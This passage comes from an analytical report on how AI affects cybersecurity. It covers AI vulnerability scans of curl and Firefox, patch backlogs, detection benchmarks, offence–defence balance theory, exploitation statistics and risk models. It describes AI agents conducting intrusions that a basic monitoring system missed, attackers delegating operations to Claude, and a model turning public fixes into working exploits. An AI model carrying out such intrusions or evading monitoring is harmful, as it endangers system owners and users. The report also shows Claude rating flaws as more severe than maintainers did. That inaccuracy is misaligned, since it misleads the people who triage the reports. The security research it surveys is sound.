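The curl scan was much smaller. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, never got direct access to Mythos Preview, so someone with access ran a scan in May and sent him the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg's team judged that one was a real vulnerability, three described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false alarms.

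Other AI tools had already checked the same code. Over the previous eight to ten months, three of them had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including perhaps a dozen for CVEs. These earlier fixes affect what any later scan can find.

Suppose a program has 50 flaws that are easy for AI to find and 50 that are hard. A scanner catches 90% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, so it finds 45 + 5 = 50, and the maintainers fix them all. A second scanner has the same catch rates, but its misses are independent of the first's. It finds 90% of the 5 remaining easy flaws and 10% of the 45 remaining hard ones, or about 9, so it looks less than a fifth as good as the first. Even a scanner that caught 20% of the hard flaws, twice the first scanner's rate, would find only 13 or 14.

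Stenberg makes the same point about curl, where the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. Mythos Preview could therefore be better than its predecessors and still find few bugs there. Mozilla's high count could likewise partly reflect how many easy bugs were left in Firefox.

But curl still had flaws to find. By 12 June the maintainers had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for one release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. AISLE (2026), which sells an AI scanner, says it found six of the 18, including the oldest issue ever reported in curl. So at least some old flaws were still in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it in May. By November the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 CVEs in the project's entire history up to May.

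AISLE attributes the flood to Stenberg's post about the Mythos Preview scan, which prompted other researchers to search curl themselves. If that is right, publicity about the scan's few findings led people to find many more weaknesses. One scan of one version of the code was a poor test of which weaknesses remained in curl, and of what Mythos Preview could have found with the kind of effort Mozilla put in.

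### Confirming findings

People have to read AI's reports before fixing any weaknesses, so the share of reports that are real matters a lot. That share depends on how "real" is defined.

In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl's maintainers 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

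- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. Either figure could be reported as the scanner's accuracy. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, so more of the same reports might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year.

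Anthropic's own figure is close to the 91%. The company pays outside security firms to check what its models find, and by 2 November they had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, or 94.2% (Anthropic, 2026). The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the rate just one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

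Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned an earlier version of this rate, 91.4%, pointing out that Anthropic's public list contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. That comparison is misleading because fixes take time. The 247 were 9% of the 2,736 findings then on the list, which is roughly consistent with a 91% rate. The rate could still fall as maintainers assess the remaining findings.

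His evidence on severity is stronger. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings that both it and the maintainers assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A count of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings would therefore be about 1.8 times as large as one based on the maintainers' ratings. Maintainers can be wrong too, but they know more about how people use their software.

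All this checking takes skilled labour. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The reports were much better than before, so the maintainers could no longer dismiss most of them quickly. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them.

### From findings to fixes

Anthropic publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source software, and a ledger that lists individual findings. At first the ledger shows only a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that Anthropic can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw before it is fixed. The dashboard gave these totals on 2 November.

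| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every finding went through every step. Of the reported findings, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic has not yet reported some of the confirmed findings, which it attributes to limited capacity.

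Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings, but Anthropic had reported some of them only days before, so the rest can't all be counted as failures. The older findings are more informative because maintainers had more time to fix them. On 22 May, the first version of the dashboard showed 1,596 reported findings and 97 patched, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Even if all 629 patches shown in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that group after more than five months, as far as Anthropic knew. Over the same period, maintainers patched 532 more findings while Anthropic reported 3,491 new ones, so the number of reported but unpatched findings rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

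VulnCheck has tracked the ledger independently. In July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the ledger still held only its original 1,611 entries, although Anthropic had claimed 23,019 findings. Garrity traced 126 published CVEs to these entries. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting one of these CVEs, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost. Garrity concluded that the evidence did not justify the hype.

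One exploited flaw in 126 is roughly what chance would produce. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, which would mean about 1.8 exploited flaws in 126. The low number is also hard to interpret, because attackers may have had no use for these flaws, or defenders may have fixed them before anyone could exploit them, which was the purpose of the programme. Garrity's figures show that outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's claim in July. Nobody outside could examine the other 21,000 or so findings, so the figures can't show that those were worthless.

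Anthropic updated the ledger shortly before Garrity's later post, but he still could not reconcile its 202 patched findings with the dashboard's 421. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A finding that waits too long for review can therefore contribute nothing, although it still counts as a discovery.

Judging by these two projects, AI has done less to speed up fixing weaknesses than finding them. OSS Scanner suggested patches for several of its curl findings. A few were almost exactly what the maintainers needed, but more often a person had to work out and write the fix. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

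### Why findings are not repaired systems

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, but warns that many users may not have installed it yet. Until they do, the published fix can help attackers work out what the flaw was.

If *nᵢ* is the number of machines exposed to flaw *i* and *uᵢ* is the share that have installed its fix, then

machine-level repairs = Σ nᵢ × uᵢ

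One fix for a program on ten million machines, installed on 80% of them, produces eight million repairs. A hundred fixes for a program on a thousand machines, each installed on half of them, produce 50,000 repairs, yet a count of findings would rank this second case a hundred times higher. Stenberg has estimated that curl has twenty to thirty billion installations, many of them in cars, televisions and kitchen equipment. Many owners of such devices don't know that they have curl, or which version.

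Even the number of flaws fixed doesn't show how many computers are safe, because a computer with nine of its ten flaws fixed may still let an attacker in through the tenth. Mozilla adds that a single serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, since an attacker must also get through other layers of protection. Fixing one flaw in the chain of flaws an attack relies on may therefore block it when fixing ten others would not.

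CVE entries don't match findings one for one. Mozilla's three CVEs covered 316 bugs, while Anthropic's dashboard lists one finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP under two CVEs.

The public knows least about whether fixes get installed. VulnCheck can look on the open internet for web servers and similar equipment that still have a known flaw, but it won't find an unpatched laptop behind an office firewall. Software makers and security companies may have that information in their telemetry, but a CVE count doesn't include it.

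### Detecting intruders

Some attackers will get in no matter how many flaws defenders fix, so defence also depends on detecting intruders. Microsoft's CTI-REALM, the one explicitly defensive benchmark in Epoch AI's index, tests part of this work. It gives a model written reports about how attackers operate, and the model has to write rules that detect the same behaviour in telemetry from computers and cloud services. The benchmark scores each rule from 0 to 1 on how well it works. A good score shows that a model can turn a description into a working rule, but not that it can decide whether a particular alarm matters or get an intruder out.

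AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* comes closer to real conditions. Over two weeks, the institute's staff used AI models to attack a separate copy of their own research platform, looking for mistakes in how they had set it up. They started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried three methods:

- A coding agent read the platform's source code. This took the least effort to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit.
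- An agent explored the running system by itself.
- A security researcher directed an agent and approved each action.

Reading the source code took the most human time, because only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the rest. The other two methods took longer to prepare but uncovered a real five-step route to other users' data. One model found it for under £150, and tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000. Those figures exclude the engineers' time, which probably cost more.

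The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, since the copy had the same monitoring as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic. This evidence is useful because many capability scores come from cyber ranges with no defenders. But it comes from one organisation's set-up, and AISI doesn't say what share of the agent's actions the more advanced system caught, or whether the alerts would have come early enough to protect the data.

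The trials with people, Bono's at Microsoft and the smaller one by Tariq and colleagues, tested a different part of detection, measuring how well people sorted and judged what they were shown. Afterwards, an organisation still has to lock the stolen account, disconnect the infected machine and work out what the intruder took, and a quicker verdict prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time.

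## Balance: comparing gains in attack and defence

A company can detect intruders faster than it did last year and still suffer more break-ins if AI has helped its attackers even more. Researchers who compare the two gains use the term **offence–defence balance**, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally describes as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them.

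The idea of a balance between attack and defence comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easier than defending, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. By an old rule of thumb, an invading army needs to be three times as large as the defending one. According to Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but scholars have debated this for decades. Lohn sets that debate aside and asks which way AI will move the balance. This is a separate question, because AI could help defenders more than attackers and still leave attackers ahead.

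### Three measures of the balance

- **Relative cost** is what an attacker must spend to achieve a given result, compared with what the defender spends.
- **Ease of success** is how well an attacker can expect to do when the two sides' spending is in a given ratio.
- **Losses at a given level of spending** are the damage that victims suffer for what they spend on defence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give a formula for relative cost. If *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* is the defender's, then

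ratio for success = D / (smallest A that gives the chosen level of success)

Suppose a bank spends $1 million on defence and an attacker needs to spend $50,000 for a 50% chance of getting in, so the ratio of defence to attack spending is 20. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $25,000, the ratio rises to 40, a shift towards attack. To measure ease of success instead, a researcher would keep the ratio at 20 and see how far the attacker's chance of getting in rises above 50%.

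Relative cost and ease of success usually move together, but losses can move in the opposite direction. If AI makes it cheaper for attackers to break into a bank, but the bank's own AI removes most intruders before they reach anything valuable, thefts become rarer even though break-ins cost less. Two analysts studying the same bank could then disagree about which side AI had helped, because one measured the cost of break-ins and the other measured losses.

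In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) argues that costs alone are misleading, and compares each side's benefits minus its costs. Her main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, largely because they needed detailed knowledge of the plant that nobody kept on a computer, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The defender did better on relative cost, but both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent, so a determined attacker might spend as much again.

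Slayton concludes that a balance between attack and defence exists only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. She attributes much of attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to defenders' poor management. If she is right, AI that helps a company keep its software up to date could matter more than AI that finds new flaws in it.

### When both sides put in more effort

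AI lets attackers and defenders search for flaws on a much larger scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine what happens when both sides increase their effort together, using a simple model of a program with *N* flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, at random. Attackers can use a flaw only if defenders have missed it, which makes it a **zero-day**, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The expected number of zero-days is

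min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N)) / N

For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attackers can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. As both search more thoroughly, defenders have already found most of the flaws that attackers find. More effort on both sides therefore favours attack at first and defence later.

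Nobody knows where real software is on this curve, because the number of remaining flaws is unknown. The curl maintainers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 after years of careful auditing, which suggests that even well-examined code can be some way from the end of the curve.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, but people using similar AI models may tend to find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would favour defenders. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If they add flaws faster than defenders find them, the later phase may never come.

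The most doubtful assumption today is that defenders fix everything they find. If they fix only half, attackers can expect to have 49 or 50 usable flaws instead of 9 when each side finds 90. The number keeps rising until both sides have found everything, with half of the flaws still open, so extra effort never starts to favour defence. The backlog of unpatched findings from Anthropic's models suggests that whether defenders ever benefit from finding more flaws may depend on the speed of repair.

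### Why attackers may gain more

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts that AI had until then helped defenders more than attackers, but gives three reasons why this could change.

The most capable AI needs a lot of computing power each time it runs. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 10,000 systems needs $10 million to check them all, while an attacker can spend $5,000 on the five that look weakest. The argument that this cost favours attackers is strong for systems unique to one company, such as its internal network. It is weaker for widely used software, because the maker of a browser can pay for one search and protect every user who installs the fix.

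CNAS also expects AI to remove the limit that human labour puts on attacks. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which CNAS attributes partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated attack takes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations with weak defences, similarly argues that replacing skilled operators with AI could produce far more attacks. The evidence for this has strengthened since both were published. GTG-1002's operators left most of the work to Claude, and several models have since completed simulated intrusions alone.

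The remaining reason is that defenders tend to need more reliable AI than attackers do. A defender whose AI wrongly shuts down a hospital's network has caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, while a criminal whose AI crashes a target can move on to another. This difference is clearest for attackers who don't mind collateral damage. A spy who wants to stay hidden for a year has to worry about mistakes too.

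The National Academies also expect attackers to benefit more in the near term, because AI can reduce the steps needed to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders have to check alerts and coordinate repairs across many teams. They think defenders could gain a lasting advantage in the longer term, because defenders can see far more of their own systems than attackers can.

### Why defenders may gain more

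Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, distinguishes efficiency from effectiveness. An attacker who does the same work in less time is more efficient, but is more effective only if they get into systems more reliably, stay undetected and achieve more of what they want.

The argument is that attackers succeed by deceiving people and systems, while defenders succeed by detecting attackers. Language models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, which helps with detection, but poor at producing original and deceptive work. The most valuable targets tend to be large organisations, which have more data for their AI to analyse and require more cunning to attack. On this argument, the defender's advantage from AI should grow with the value of the target.

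Maschmeyer tests this against three cases. In mid-2025 an AI system from the company XBOW topped the rankings on HackerOne, a website where people report flaws for rewards. It had submitted nearly 1,000 reports, but a researcher who examined its profile found many of them fairly basic. GTG-1002 relied on well-known tools and failed against most of its targets. A small group that used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government systems needed more than 1,000 prompts to take 150 gigabytes of data. A month earlier, human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much from the same government.

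These cases fit the argument, but they can't show that AI made the attackers less effective. Nobody knows how many of GTG-1002's targets a human team would have breached with the same few hours of attention. The amount of data stolen also depends on what the victim stored, and 150 gigabytes of tax records may be worth more than a much larger collection of old video.

Maschmeyer says the prediction will hold only if both sides adopt AI, defenders patch the flaws they find, and AI development does not move to a kind of model that lacks the limitations of current ones.

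### The evidence on the points in dispute

CNAS and Maschmeyer disagree most clearly about what AI can do in the difficult parts of an attack. Maschmeyer wrote in April 2026 that models struggled to create original exploits, but this is no longer safe to assume because GPT-6 Astra later succeeded against a hardened browser and operating system.

The claim about deception has held up better, since evasion was the one skill at which GPT-6 Astra barely improved in Irregular's tests. But a basic alerting system missed the agents that AISI ran on a copy of its own platform, so an agent that is poor at hiding could still succeed against an organisation that doesn't monitor its systems carefully.

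They also differ on how much a larger number of attacks matters. CNAS starts from the familiar point that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Lohn lists this among the attackers' advantages, but also lists a defensive counterpart, which is that an attacker has to get through every layer of defence. If *n* is the number of attempts and each of *k* independent layers lets through a share *p*, then

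expected successes = n × pᵏ

With 1,000 attempts and three layers of defence that each stop 90% of the attempts reaching them, one attack succeeds on average. If AI multiplies the attempts by ten, ten succeed, but defenders who can afford a fourth layer of the same quality can bring the number back to one. This calculation assumes that the layers are independent, which may not hold if, for example, an attacker with a stolen administrator's password can get past several at once.

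Maschmeyer's condition about patching is the most doubtful. Tenable, a security company that analysed its own customers' data alongside Verizon's 2026 report, found that organisations were taking longer to patch known and exploited flaws, while the number of flaws needing urgent attention was rising fast.

### The case against a single answer

Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature for why attackers have the advantage and nine for why defenders do, along with 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict. For each, he considered how AI might change it at several levels of progress, from the AI of early 2025 to systems that break what now seem to be hard limits. He identified 44 expected effects, some helping attackers and others helping defenders, and concluded that the subject has too many sides for one overall answer.

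AI may shift the balance between attack and defence in opposite directions for different targets at the same time. A large bank can run AI on its telemetry day and night, while a dentist's office may have no telemetry and nobody to read it. The same year's progress could therefore make the bank safer and the dentist less safe. The effect also depends on the attacker. An AI that replaces skilled hackers helps a lone criminal more than it helps a government that already has hundreds of them.

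The other two positions are compatible with much of this. Maschmeyer's claim that defence will benefit is mainly about conflict between states, and he expects crime against poorly protected organisations to get worse. CNAS writes that the advantage "will vary across tools and their capabilities". CNAS and Maschmeyer still disagree about attacks by capable states on well-defended targets. CNAS fears faster and more useful attacks, while Maschmeyer expects fewer.

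The list of 44 effects doesn't show how large each one is, and one large effect could outweigh the other 43. Lohn calls the assessments preliminary, and a government can't use them to predict whether damage will increase next year.

### What the outcome records show

Records of real attacks might settle questions that the theories can't. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) covers flaws first known to have been exploited between January and June 2026. Taken at face value, their figures support different conclusions.

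| Measure | Source | Change | Seems to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from CVE publication to known exploitation | VulnCheck | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 | Attack |
| Share of exploited flaws used on or before the day of publication | VulnCheck | 28.9% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 | Defence |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of new CVEs | VulnCheck | 1.9% in early 2025, 1.4% in early 2026 | Defence |
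| Median time an intruder goes undetected | Mandiant | 11 days in 2024, 14 in 2025 | Attack |
| Intrusions that the victim noticed first | Mandiant | 43% in 2024, 52% in 2025 | Defence |
| Median time before one criminal group hands access to another | Mandiant | Over 8 hours in 2022, 22 seconds in 2025 | Attack |

Mandiant's data end in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they can't show how the models of 2026 affected the balance between attack and defence.

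### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Kutscher reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to an estimated −7 days in 2025. The number is negative because Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, and attackers often exploit a flaw before it has one. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier values of 63 days for 2018 and −1 for 2024. Most of the fall therefore came before AI could do much of the work of exploiting flaws.

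A mean of −7 days doesn't show that attackers usually strike a week before the patch. If they exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is also −7. One zero-day that a spy has used for months can outweigh many ordinary cases. Better detection can also lower the mean, because investigators who discover that an attack began earlier than they had thought will record an earlier date.

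VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE entry, which it uses as a stand-in for when defenders often learn of a flaw. The median fell from 120 to 80 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But Garrity's breakdown of the same data suggests that attackers did not simply get faster:

| When attackers were first known to exploit the flaw | 2025 (884 flaws) | January–June 2026 (495 flaws) |
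|---|---|---|
| On or before publication, or with no CVE yet published | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

In both periods, attackers had exploited 38–39% of these flaws within the first month. The median fell mainly because a smaller share were more than a year old. That could happen even if attackers were no faster. A flaw published in May 2026 counts towards the January to June figure only if someone exploits it within weeks. When the number of new CVEs rises, as it did that spring, a larger share of the flaws available to exploit are new, which lowers the median.

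VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the share exploited on or before publication rose in 2025, from 23.6% in 2024. The 2026 figure is back at its 2024 level, so neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of a trend.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws would reach about 990 in 2026, 12% more than in 2025, if the pace of the first half of the year continued. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reported a much steeper rise in 2025, from 71 to 146. It counted only newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, while VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers used for the first time. Comparing Rapid7's figure for one year with VulnCheck's for the next would therefore show a surge that neither company measured.

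VulnCheck's 1.4% is a ratio, so it can fall because attackers exploited fewer flaws or because people catalogued more. In this case, the number of exploited flaws grew, but the number of CVEs grew faster. Changes in cataloguing will soon distort the ratio further. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally, instead of grouping them. Under the new practice, the 316 bugs that Mozilla once put into three CVEs could have produced 316 entries, which would have lowered the ratio even if attackers had done nothing differently.

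VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 CVEs known to have been discovered with AI, or 1.3%. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that, for now, frontier models seemed more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The 1.3% is weak support for this, because it is almost the same as the ratio for all CVEs and covers only flaws that someone reported. Attackers who find flaws with AI have no reason to report them or to say how they found them.

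AI can also raise the number of exploited flaws by giving attackers more software to attack. Garrity found known cases of attackers exploiting AI agents, tools for building models, and gateways that connect companies to AI services. Those attacks would count towards the total even if the attackers used no AI.

Counts of published exploits are even less reliable. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, and the number of that year's flaws with an exploit rose 16.5%. The company linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work.

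### The gap between a published fix and an update

Some of the time pressure on defenders comes from how they release fixes. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before sending it to users, so attackers can study it in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment on whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this delay.

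The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours for each attempt and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working exploit for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version.

The $1,000 figure excludes most of what the researchers spent. Their Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, or about $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker who copied the method would not have to repeat all of that work, so he would probably spend between $1,000 and $17,000.

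The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same unpublished flaw as well as the published fix. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder. A similar effort against Chrome, at a similar total cost, failed. The researchers don't treat that failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, and they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

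The experiment measures what an attacker could do, not how often attackers do it. It also shows how much the balance can depend on a defender's update schedule. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which shortens the gap however good the attacker's model is. Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly updates are fast enough, because their exploits took less than two days to develop.

### How intruders get in and how long they stay

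Mandiant found that the median time between a first break-in and a second criminal group gaining access fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds. Mandiant attributes this to a change in how criminals cooperate, though a fall that large might suggest automation by AI. The group that breaks in used to sell its access on underground markets. It now often installs its partner's malware during the first break-in, which gives the partner access almost immediately.

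The time intruders go undetected also rose partly because of which cases Mandiant investigated. Espionage groups and North Koreans who get jobs at Western companies under false identities both try to stay hidden, and the median time before detection was 122 days for each. Mandiant handled enough of these cases in 2025 to raise the overall median from 11 to 14 days. Better detection could also raise the median, because a company that finds a spy who has been in its network for a year becomes safer but adds a very long stay to the statistics.

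Exploited flaws started 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data, close to the 31% in Verizon's. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6%, which Kutscher links to better automated filters, while phishing by telephone rose to 11%. These are shares of a total, so one cause's share can fall because another cause has grown. The move from email to telephone also shows why a gain in one kind of defence may reduce intrusions by less than expected.

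Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. Using AI to build tools seldom leaves a trace, so this is better evidence about how attackers got in than about how they prepared.

### Reported losses

Losses are the closest measure of what people want defence to prevent, but yearly totals are hard to compare because a few huge cases dominate them. Suppose victims reported $20 billion in losses one year and $26 billion the next. A single theft the size of Binance's, at $6.34 billion, would account for the whole increase. AI's known part in that theft was the abuse of one internal tool, so the increase would be very weak evidence of AI's effect.

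Loss totals also depend on which victims report, as the handful of complaints to the FBI linked to EvilTokens suggests. If a publicity campaign persuaded twice as many victims to complain, reported losses could double even if actual losses fell.

To measure losses at a given level of spending, a researcher also needs to know what each side spent. Lohn cites earlier work in which estimates of the cost of attacks differed by a factor of a million. With figures that uncertain, nobody can calculate a reliable balance for cyberspace as a whole, with or without AI.

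### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that so many failures in one week had drawn attention to AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

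Large organisations have outages all the time, and some will fall close together by chance, so five in a week may not be a pattern. Statements made within days of an outage can't completely rule out an attack, since some intruders stay hidden for months. But there is no reason to count these outages as AI-assisted attacks without positive evidence.

One of the outages, the National Security Agency's, was linked to AI through defence. Organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of patching. If that is right, AI contributed by finding the flaws, but people decided how quickly to install the fixes and how much to test them first.

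This case would not appear in a record of attacks, though a record of AI-related incidents might list it alongside thefts and break-ins. In a comparison of attack and defence, it counts as a drawback of defence. Whether that drawback was worth accepting depends on what attackers would have done with the unpatched flaws, which nobody observed.

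## Risk: turning measurements into estimates of harm

A company deciding whether to release an AI model can't wait for records of attacks. It has test scores and perhaps a user trial, and it needs to know how much harm the release might add. To get from a score to an estimate of harm, someone has to add the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and what each success costs the victim:

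expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

AI can change any of these four factors, and the changes multiply. If it raises each by 20%, expected harm roughly doubles, although no single increase would look alarming.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate these factors with and without AI. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, chosen because they were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. They range from an amateur diverting an invoice payment to a top state unit stealing weapons designs.

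### A ransomware gang without AI

One of the nine scenarios covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The attacker is a criminal group of about ten people that rents its ransomware from a larger operator. The victim has 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group gets in through a flaw in the firm's internet-facing software, steals data and encrypts files. It then demands money to unlock the files and keep the stolen data private.

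The team first estimated the risk without AI, using police and industry reports, past cases and an expert's review.

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

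The estimate of ten groups rests on a chain of assumptions. The team started with about 700 renters of ransomware and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. It assumed that 80 of those 200 would target firms like these, that 32 of the 80 would both steal and encrypt data, and that about 10 of the 32 would get in through a software flaw. For the ransom figure, the team assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 and the rest pay nothing.

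For the chance of success, the team multiplied the chances of nine steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous one had worked. The steps are getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, exploring the network, moving through it, collecting data, keeping control of the infected machines, sending the data out and encrypting the files:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

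The expected harm, with losses rounded to $0.8 million per attack, is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

This represents 128 successful attacks.

The number of attempts is especially uncertain. Murray and colleagues calculated 150 from the working time each attack takes, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from how many ransoms a group might need to stay motivated. They settled on 200. But the two higher figures are based on a success rate of about 10%, while the rate in the model is 6.4%. At that rate, the two figures would rise to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the stated range, and using either would make the estimated yearly harm about three times as large.

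As a check, the team scaled up the gangs' income to cover everyone who rents ransomware and got about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. This suggests the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude, but the match depends on the team's guess that about 3,000 people rent ransomware.

### Asking experts what AI would change

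The next step is to link each factor to a benchmark. The team used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws from bug bounty programmes. An expert would consider, for example, how likely the gang is to get administrator rights if it has full use of an AI that can reliably solve a given task but nothing harder.

Each expert estimated ten factors for each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, making 50 sets of estimates per person. Each set had a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

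Nine of the 43 people Murray and colleagues approached took part, and they covered only the small-firm scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate experts in five roles, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. The simulated experts also answered for the small-firm scenario, so their answers can be compared with the human participants' answers there.

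The team also had to turn an AI's score into a "hardest task", which is awkward because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This gives the system credit for some easy tasks it failed and none for the three hard ones it solved.

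### Combining the uncertainties

Each expert's answers become a set of probability distributions, one for each factor. A computer then combines them by **Monte Carlo simulation**, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs:

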